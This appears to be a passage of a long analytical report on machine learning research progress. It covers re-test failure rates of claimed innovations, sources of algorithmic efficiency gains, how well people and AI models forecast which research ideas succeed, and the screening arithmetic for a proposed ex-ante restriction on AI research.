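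As of December 2026, Muon is successful, but early claims about it were probably too high. Even a 1.55-fold speedup equals less than four months of growth in training budgets. Muon would have failed a re-test that required the claimed twofold speedup, although several leading developers use it.

### Audits in four other fields

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. In the original version, the generator minimises log(1 − D), which gives it little to learn from when its images are bad. In the non-saturating version, it maximises log D instead. If D is 0.01, the gradient with respect to the discriminator's final score has size 0.01 in the original version and 0.99 in the non-saturating one.

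Researchers proposed many further variants. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared leading ones and found that most reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. They found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, and suggested that reported improvements could come more from larger computing budgets and tuning than from the new methods.

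Pruning removes parameters from a network to make it smaller or faster. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), by Blalock and colleagues, collected results from 81 papers. The papers used such different networks, datasets and measures that it was hard to tell which methods were better. For example, one method might remove 80% of a network's parameters and lower its accuracy by 1 point, while another removes 60% from a different network and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. The audit shows that many claims of progress lacked the comparisons needed to support them, but without those comparisons it cannot give a failure rate.

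Metric learning trains a network to place similar items close together, such as two photographs of the same kind of bird. Papers had reported large advances over methods about a decade old. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave and colleagues compared old and new methods under the same conditions and found that the improvements were marginal at best.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) examined neural networks that predict what a user will like from other users' choices, drawn from papers at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. The researchers managed to reproduce 12 of them. Simple methods, such as recommending whatever the most similar users liked, could outperform 11 of those 12. None of the neural networks was consistently better than older learning methods such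 as matrix factorization, which describes every user and product with a short list of numbers.

### Comparing the failure rates

| Re-test | What counts as success | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer changes, Narang and colleagues | Lower loss and better scores on all four tasks | 45 of 51 (88%) |
| Transformer changes, Zhao and colleagues | Several criteria, from lenient to strict | 13 to 18 of 19 (68–95%) |
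| Optimizers, Schmidt and colleagues | Consistently better than Adam | All |
| Optimizers, Kasimbeg and colleagues | Higher overall score than the baseline | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Optimizers, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* | Twice as fast as well-tuned AdamW | 10 of 10 |
| The same study, at 1.2 billion parameters | Any speedup over AdamW | 0 of 3 |
| GANs, Lucic and colleagues | Consistently better than the non-saturating GAN | All |
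| Pruning, *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* | No common standard | No rate |
| Metric learning, *A Metric Learning Reality Check* | More than a marginal gain under equal conditions | Few or no clear successes |
| Recommenders, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Simple methods do not outperform it | 11 of 12 (92%) |

Most of the rates are high, so the transformer result is not unusual. But averaging them would be meaningless, because the criteria differ too much. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, every method fails if it must be twice as fast and succeeds if it only has to be faster. The samples differ too. The three optimizers tested at 1.2 billion parameters had already done well in smaller models, and the recommender audit's rate leaves out methods that the researchers could not reproduce.

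The choice of fields probably also raises the failure rates, since researchers are more likely to audit a field if they suspect a problem. The AlgoPerf organisers, for example, already believed that poor comparisons had held back progress. Suppose 30% of new methods fail in half of all fields and 90% fail in the other half, for a true average of 60%. If researchers are four times as likely to audit a field from the worse half, the average across audited fields will be 78%.

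The audits still point to a common cause. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt criticised papers for failing to identify where their gains came from. Researchers may introduce a new method while also tuning more carefully or using a better training recipe. If the older method does not get the same improvements, the new method gets credit for all of them. In neural architecture search, for example, CutOut improved results more than the choice of search method did. Ablations can separate the causes, but only if researchers retune each version. Lipton and Steinhardt agreed that the field corrects such problems over time, but said it does so through repeated debate about standards.

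*ReproBridge* (2026) found a more favourable result. It tested whether an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could reproduce 1,029 results from published machine learning research. Using the original code, the agent reproduced 72% to 74% of them, depending on which AI model checked its work for invalid shortcuts. With improved code and instructions, it reproduced 92% to 94%, so many of the initial failures came from how the researchers had packaged their work. But this test differs from the audits above, since anyone who ran NewOpt's code with the same under-tuned baseline would reproduce its twofold speedup.

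## Which innovations the leading models contain and what they contributed

Muon's speedup in re-tests was smaller than advertised, but developers of several of the largest open models still adopted it, so re-tests alone cannot show which ideas matter. Researchers can also list the methods used in the leading models and estimate how much each one contributed.

### Thirty-six innovations in two open models

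Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models built on earlier ones, so the list also covers LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. It includes any method the developers used in pretraining (the initial training on text), regardless of how often other papers cited it.

For each method, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including the ablations. Barnett used the speed of the hardware as a second measure.

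| Innovation | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into word fragments | 2016 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMS normalisation | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips | 2020 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

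Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could test them in a few training steps.

Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the methods under a legal limit on compute equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would also have allowed about half. However, among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount required grew about 2.5 times per year.

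The list leaves out the ideas that developers rejected and understates the compute needed to find a good one. If ten ideas each take 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to test and one works, the search takes 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A limit that allowed the successful experiment might have stopped one team from running all ten, though ten teams could still have tried one idea each. Barnett acknowledges that the figures omit failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm a method in larger models. But researchers under a limit would probably use their compute more carefully.

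### The search for a 22,000-fold gain

A list of methods does not show how much each one helped. In 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which innovations were responsible.

Researchers started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, reverted one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

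| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of an older activation function | 1.17 |
| RMS normalisation instead of the standard kind | 1.09 |
| Different learning rate schedules | below 1.05 |

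The separate gains from the tested changes and the move from LSTMs to transformers multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was a factor of 7.9, so the gains overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components suit one another, so putting one old part into a modern model does more damage than that part did in its original setting.

The size of the overlap is uncertain. The figure of 7.9 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while individual runs gave 5.9. For four changes made since 2017, the total predicted from the separate gains was 3.55, but the fitted curves gave 1.33 and individual runs gave 2.7.

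Some innovations were hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other studies: about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text. Multiplying these together and by 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

A scale-dependent gain could fill much of this gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute C:

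loss = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A is a constant for each architecture, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If both reach the same loss and the transformer uses compute C, the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's is proportional to

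C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A transformer with 2017-style components had an α of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the later changes gave a roughly constant gain as compute grew.

The second scale-dependent gain came from a better balance between model size and data. Influential advice from 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. A 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, recommended scaling both equally, to about 3.2 times their previous size. Following the older advice wastes more compute as budgets grow, because the model becomes too large for the amount of text.

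Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 balance | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The log scale suits gains that multiply because a fourfold gain counts as two twofold gains. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from data, methods the researchers did not test, or errors in the extrapolation.

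If this account is right, a few changes produced most of the gains, so rapid progress is compatible with the high failure rates in re-tests. Larger budgets also increased the gain from ideas that developers already had. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of 2.

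### How much the extrapolation can bear

The experiments behind this account were tiny, using texts 128 tokens long and final runs that took three days on eight GPUs. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho objected that an earlier version of the study had extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and that scale-dependence could change with scale.

Small errors in α greatly change the estimate when extrapolating this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the constant A fixed instead, though the second method also changes the losses in the range they had measured. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case, but its size is very uncertain.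 They also acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap, since older baselines are often poorly tuned.

The 22,000-fold estimate is uncertain too, so coming within a factor of 6.5 of it is only weak confirmation. Ho points out that his earlier method assumed all laboratories had equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is clearly false. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this kind of bias might reduce the estimate about tenfold.

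### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues compared models by their loss on one collection of text, so they could not measure the benefit of better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used benchmark scores instead. It combined seven published model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave 3.7.

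Patel and Han describe the recipe and data gains as mostly independent because adding the two effects predicted the benchmark scores well. But the gains overlapped when measured in compute. Multiplying them would give an improvement of about 44 times, while the joint improvement was 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years. That is about a third of the product, much as in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

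The result is consistent with the transformer's large role, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. It suggests that once developers had the right basic architecture, choosing better text helped small models more than changing the recipe did. Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less in large models, which can absorb more mediocre text. They also argue that many recipe changes were valuable because they kept large training runs stable, a benefit that small experiments hardly measure.

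Beren Millidge also emphasised data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but saw signs that leading developers were becoming more willing to change architectures and optimizers than in 2022–2024. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both matter, and that data better explains why models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute. His best guess is that training efficiency, including post-training, improves about tenfold each year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. This total is too uncertain for anyone to assign reliable shares to individual methods.

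### Hyper-connections in DeepSeek's models

Zhao and colleagues found that hyper-connections and attention residuals both made their models worse, but developers of much larger models report benefits from both. Model size could explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, used hyper-connections.

This appears to be a mistake. DeepSeek lists modified hyper-connections among V4's upgrades over V3 and says they strengthen "conventional residual connections", the single stream of an ordinary transformer. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced the modified form about a year after V3 came out. V4 was therefore the first DeepSeek flagship with hyper-connections, and it used the modified form, not the plain one.

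The equation for hyper-connections shows why the difference matters:

X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l))

X(l) holds the parallel streams before layer l, and F is the layer. A combines the streams into one input, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the old streams. If B made the signal 5% stronger at every layer, 60 layers would make it about 19 times stronger. DeepSeek's limits on B prevent this at any depth, because the product of two matrices that meet the limits also meets them.

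The evidence therefore conflicts less than it first seems, since Zhao and colleagues did not test the modified form.

It is harder to say how much that form contributed to V4. Xie and colleagues report "tangible performance improvements", but V4 also introduced new attention and a new optimizer, so we can't separate their effects using its scores. DeepSeek acknowledges that, "to minimize risk", it kept many components that had passed preliminary tests. It plans to reduce the design to its essentials, and some parts may turn out to be unnecessary.

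### Attention residuals in Kimi K3

In an ordinary transformer, each part of a layer receives the sum of all earlier outputs, with equal weight for each. *Attention Residuals* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi team, replaced this sum with a weighted average:

h(l) = Σᵢ α(i→l) v(i)

Here v(i) is an earlier output and h(l) is the input to part l. The model computes the weights α using attention across layers instead of across words. It multiplies a learned query w(l) by a normalised version of each v(i), then applies softmax.

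Kimi used the method in K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that K3 saves memory by grouping its 93 layers into eight blocks, so each part chooses among at most nine sources. The paper also found that K3's queries effectively used only about 8% of their width, so the method may work with much smaller queries. Raschka reports a small but consistent improvement in loss and task scores, with about 4% overhead in training and 2% when running the model.

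The version in the re-test started its queries at random values, whereas Moonshot's original method started them at zero, according to *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026). Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals* that starting at zero gives every earlier output the same weight at first.

The random start probably did little harm, however. Each query in the smaller models had 2,048 entries with a typical size of 0.02, so its dot product with a normalised output would be about 0.02 × √2,048 ≈ 0.9. Scores of that size would make the initial weights quite uneven, but Zhao and colleagues divided each score by √2,048. This reduced the scores to about 0.02, so the weights started within a few percent of one another.

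That division changes the original method by making the scores about 45 times less sensitive to the queries. The re-test also used one query per layer, while K3 has separate queries for the attention and feed-forward parts. Either change could have weakened the method, but finding out would require new training runs.

A second developer, the Russian company Yandex, has adopted attention residuals in a smaller model, combining them with Kimi Delta Attention and Muon. The model, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, similar to the larger models in the re-test. Computation per token alone is therefore unlikely to explain the different outcomes. Total size and training length remain possible explanations, since Yandex used 17.5 trillion tokens for general pretraining, about 760 times as many as Zhao and colleagues.

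### What adoption proves

A developer that uses a new method in a large model risks an expensive training run, so adoption is good evidence that the method does no serious harm at that size. It is weaker evidence that the method helps. For example, Kimi's 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency comes from all the changes in K3 combined, and even that is equivalent to less than eight months of growth in training budgets.

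Developers also copy one another and inherit designs from their own earlier models. If three companies adopt a method because the first one reported success, all three decisions may rest on a single test. Adoption is stronger evidence that a method helps when the second developer runs its own experiments. Yandex did this by training successive configurations from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. It also reported changes that gave no gains, which developers seldom do.

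A method's absence from leading models is only provisional evidence that it failed. Neither of the two 2024 models in Barnett's inventory used Muon, linear attention, attention residuals or hyper-connections. By late 2026, leading open models used all four, though hyper-connections only in modified form. Anyone who had treated the inventory as a list of successful methods would have classified all four as failures less than two years before these models adopted them.

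Secrecy makes both kinds of error more likely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divided improvements in benchmark scores into the effects of compute, progress shared across the industry, company-specific advantages and differences between individual models. For the smallest models that reached a fixed score, shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to the gain in efficiency. This suggests that inventories of open models miss a substantial part of what works. It does not show that closed laboratories have a secret replacement for the transformer, because their advantages could include better data and engineering as well as unpublished architectures. Closed laboratories also keep their failed experiments private, so outsiders cannot calculate how often ideas fail at the frontier.

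## How well people and AI models predict which ideas will work

A regulator could accept a high failure rate if the failures were easy to recognise before anyone used much compute on them. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether people and language models can recognise them in advance.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, described two research ideas with the same goal and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They built the pairs in four steps:

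1. Collect papers from leading AI conferences and drop those that do not report experiments on a method.
2. Use a language model to extract the goal, the ideas and the results, and to summarise each idea without its results. For an older method, summarise the paper that introduced it, since a competing paper may describe it briefly or unfairly.
3. Pair only ideas from the same paper, so that differences in training settings or data are less likely to decide the outcome.
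4. Label the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one, and drop ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

The dataset has 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers in four rounds, and the share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

A language model might do well by remembering published results, so every test pair contains at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, which Wen and colleagues give as the main model's knowledge cutoff. Their system could look up related papers, but only older ones.

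The researchers also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. It did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make it more likely to pick them. A language model then suggested 289 other features that the system might rely on, such as more complex mathematics. Accuracy averaged 81% when such a feature pointed to the right answer and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one. Superficial features therefore helped somewhat but do not explain the whole result.

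| Forecaster | Test pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with paper search | 1,585 | 51.9% |
| The same, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 45 on language processing | 64.4% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 on language processing | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 on language processing | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 33 unpublished | 63.6% |

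The experts got 22 of 45 pairs right, about what coin flips would give. But with so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be between about 34% and 64%. They also spent only nine minutes on each prediction. The figure for the best experts is too high because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same pairs. The fine-tuned system got 29 right, and random guessing would get at least that many about 4% of the time.

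GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, but the scoring method may have made it look worse than it was. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed the second time, and Wen and colleagues counted the pair as wrong if the two answers disagreed. Under this rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, not 50%. If a model gave conflicting answers on 20% of the pairs and scored 52% overall, it would be right on 65% of the rest.

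A more serious limitation is that the labels come from the papers' own results. Re-tests have shown that a new method often wins in its inventors' paper because they tuned the baseline poorly. A model that predicts such wins has learned something about what researchers publish, which only partly matches what works.

The 33 unpublished pairs avoid this problem. Each compares a new way of prompting language models with its baseline, and researchers had completed the experiments regardless of how the new method performed. The system got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. A forecaster who always chose the baseline could also do well on such pairs if most new ideas fail.

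*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports the finding that training improves this skill. Its small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models, though the test again used published results in language processing.

### Ratings before and after the experiments

Forecasters might do better if they could rate each idea in detail instead of picking a winner. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such ratings predict results in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea and writing a short paper about it. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the other 24. The researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method.

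Expert reviewers first scored the ideas alone, from 1 to 10. Reviewers from a similar group then scored the finished projects without knowing who or what had proposed the ideas.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
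| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

A funder who relied on the scores given before the experiments would have preferred the AI's ideas. After the experiments, the AI's ideas scored lower than the human ones on every measure, although 43 projects were too few to make these differences statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures.

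Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between reviewers' scores before and after the ideas were tested. The average score for human ideas held steady, but this can happen when some ideas' scores rise and others fall, so it does not show that reviewers could tell which ideas would succeed. The AI ideas that excited reviewers most at first tended to excite them less once they saw the results.

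These were small projects, chosen because one person could finish them in three months, so the result may not apply to new architectures. The unpublished ideas in the study by Wen and colleagues also came from this line of research, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

### Agreement with experts

In some research, no quick experiment can settle which idea is better, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about both.

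The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference 60% of the time, while other researchers matched it an estimated 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the other 18. On those, models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question most directly, though they were instructed not to focus on this.

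Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting which ideas would work, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

The human figure of 77% applies only to clear-cut cases. Before discussion and filtering, two researchers preferred the same proposal just 53% of the time. This also limits how accurate they can have been. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each identify it with probability p and make independent errors, they agree with probability

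p² + (1 − p)²

If two researchers judge independently and each is right with probability p, they agree 53% of the time when p = 0.62 and 77% of the time when p = 0.87. These values of p are upper limits, because researchers who share a bias agree more often without being right more often. Experts can agree that an idea is exciting and all be wrong, as happened with capsule networks.

Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. An experiment could settle many of these. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers and the model both had too little information, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model could not search the web. More time might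 raise both scores, but they would still measure agreement rather than whether the ideas work.

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations instead of using expert opinion. But capsule networks led to a series of follow-up papers, so they would probably have ranked highly on this measure.

### What experiments add

Researchers can usually try an idea in a small model before judging it, rather than relying on its description alone. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well people and AI models use such trials in eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or training a language model from scratch. The person or model being tested proposes an experiment, a separate AI model programs and runs it, and the results guide the next proposal. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip.

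They measured skill by the compute needed to reach a given score. If the best human attempt needs 40 hours and a model's needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. At least two experts had attempted each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

The contrast with *TASTE* suggests that models benefit greatly from seeing results, although the two tests also differ in subject and in the models they cover. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, which suits trial and error. They also found that the quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Finding a good solution sooner is a different skill from predicting whether a particular idea will work.

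Small experiments also don't settle how an idea will perform in a large model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a 2025 interview with Jeff Dean and transformer co-inventor Noam Shazeer, both senior Google researchers. According to Scher, they reported that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly, so finding the promising ones takes larger experiments. MiniMax had the same experience with linear attention.

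Small trials are still much more informative than no trials. In the re-test by Zhao and colleagues, results at 1.2 billion parameters mostly predicted those at 3 billion, although HybridNorm's training collapsed. But that was only a 2.5-fold increase. Kimi K3 has more than 900 times as many parameters as the larger models in that study, and a trend can reverse several times over that range.

### The alarm over H3 and Hyena

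In 2023 some AI safety researchers feared that their own field's work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained network, had helped to make AI more capable. In 2022 Anthropic researchers had studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. Fu, Dao and colleagues then used a test based on this behaviour in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They found that existing state-space models were bad at recalling and comparing earlier words, and designed a new layer, H3, to fix this.

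Poli, Massaroli and colleagues introduced Hyena in early 2023, and its design also drew on recall tests from interpretability. Hyena replaced attention with long convolutions, and they reported that it matched a transformer while using 20% less training compute on texts of about 2,000 tokens.

In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), Magdalena Wache presented H3 as a real example of a risk that had previously seemed mostly theoretical. Publishing an explanation of how transformers work could speed up AI more than it improves safety if it helps people build something better. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan recommended first showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a small trusted group, and publishing the rest widely.

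Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer. Hyena's reported saving equals a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25, about as much as training budgets grow in two months. In late 2023, *Zoology* showed that gated convolutions, the family that includes Hyena, were still much worse than attention at recall. None of the leading open models compared earlier, from MiniMax-M2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses H3 or Hyena.

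But Mamba's basic block is partly based on H3's, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combines Mamba layers with attention. So as of December 2026, the alarm looks like a false positive about H3 and Hyena themselves, but less clearly so about the line of research they belonged to.

How much interpretability contributed is also uncertain. It supplied a useful test and a reason to care about recall, but Graves and colleagues had already given neural Turing machines a similar recall task in 2014. Someone might well have found the same weakness without the work on induction heads. Judging whether publishing that work was a mistake would require knowing what the new architectures would eventually add and how much later they would have appeared without it.

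### From two ideas to thousands

The best result for predictions from written descriptions alone is the fine-tuned system's 64% to 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance. Experts showed no clear advantage over chance in the one study that checked their predictions against experimental results. A small experiment gives better information, particularly about failures, but nobody has measured its accuracy across a broad set of ideas in a way that allows a direct comparison. A large run gives the most conclusive evidence, but by the time it finishes, the developer already has the more capable model.

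Even 77% accuracy would be much less useful for finding a rare advance. In a knockout tournament between 1,024 ideas, the best idea has to win ten comparisons in a row. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the chance of that is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. At 64%, it is about 1%. Both are far better than the 0.1% chance of picking the best idea at random, but the judge would still nearly always miss it. A real judge might do better in the early rounds, where the best idea would often face a very poor one.

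The tests also leave out much of what makes the task hard. Every pair has a winner, so the forecaster never has to consider whether both ideas are useless. Wen and colleagues removed ties, and Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in score. Among thousands of real proposals, most may differ very little, and a judge who mistakes only a small share of the failures for advances can still pick far more failures than advances.

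The label "better" also does not record the size of an improvement, so a method that beats its baseline by half a percentage point counts as much as one that changes the whole field. A model can learn from the many ordinary improvements in the 6,000 training pairs, but there have been very few advances as large as the transformer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* proposes using its models to shortlist promising ideas, but acknowledges that its experiments do not yet show how well this would work.

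## What the failure rates mean for restricting research in advance

Ex-ante restriction limits research before anyone has shown its effect on capability. A regulator has to decide which projects to stop, but it doesn't have to find the single best idea among thousands. It may accept stopping many harmless projects to keep dangerous advances from getting through. The worse its predictions are, the more harmless projects it must stop to block the same number of dangerous ones. Whether that makes restriction a mistake depends on how much harm comes from stopping a harmless project compared with allowing a dangerous one.

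### What a reviewer would have to judge

Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would "materially advance" toward artificial superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. It covers training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop it. It also covers better AI chips and ways of training one model across many scattered clusters. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

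An international technical body would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the body review it. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. The body could move research between the classes as conditions changed.

The draft does not assign particular methods to either class. Scher later studied how governments could verify such rules, but left open which research they should restrict. Barnett (2026) also left this open in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of a ban on research into better algorithms as medium, meaning that it would take significant effort to implement. All three researchers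 work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped to write the draft agreement.

How much research a ban covers depends heavily on its wording. In their commentary on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues go further than the article's text and write that the ban would need to cover all research that "might" make AI more capable or more efficient to train. That standard would have covered capsule networks in 2017 and nearly every optimizer and attention variant since. Covering only research that "materially" improves capability or training efficiency would set a much higher bar, which most methods that beat a baseline would not meet.

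But small gains add up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and that the transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold reduction, or nearly two years of progress. A 1.25-fold reduction equals less than three months at that rate, so a reviewer might allow it. Ten of them would combine into a reduction of about 9.3-fold, more than the transformer's, if they did not overlap. A reviewer would therefore have to judge whether an idea works, whether it still works in larger models, and what other people might combine it with.

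### Screening a thousand projects

Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 projects, 5% of which are real advances, and correctly classifies 80% of the advances and 80% of the rest.

1. The reviewer flags 40 of the 50 advances and misses 10.
2. The reviewer also flags 190 of the 950 harmless projects.
3. Only 40 of the 230 flags are correct, or 17%.

In general, if p is the base rate, s the share of advances that the reviewer flags and f the share of harmless projects that the reviewer flags by mistake, then

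share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

| Advances among 1,000 projects | Reviewer's accuracy on both kinds | Projects flagged | Correct flags | Advances missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 230 | 40 (17%) | 10 |
| 100 | 80% | 260 | 80 (31%) | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 206 | 8 (4%) | 2 |
| 50 | 70% | 320 | 35 (11%) | 15 |
| 50 | 90% | 140 | 45 (32%) | 5 |

If the pool contains ten advances and the reviewer's errors are independent, a reviewer who catches 80% of advances has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of catching all ten. Raising that chance to 90% would require catching 99% of advances. The reviewer could do this by flagging projects more readily, but would also flag more harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer gives every project a score, and the scores of advances and harmless projects follow two bell curves of equal width. A reviewer who starts at 80% accuracy on both would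 have to flag 74% of the harmless projects, about 700 of the 950, to catch 99% of advances.

Adding a second reviewer reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the regulator restricts a project only when both reviewers flag it, the false positives in the first example fall from 190 to 38, but the missed advances rise from 10 to 18. If one flag is enough, the missed advances fall to 2, but the false positives rise to 342. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two reviewers' errors are independent.

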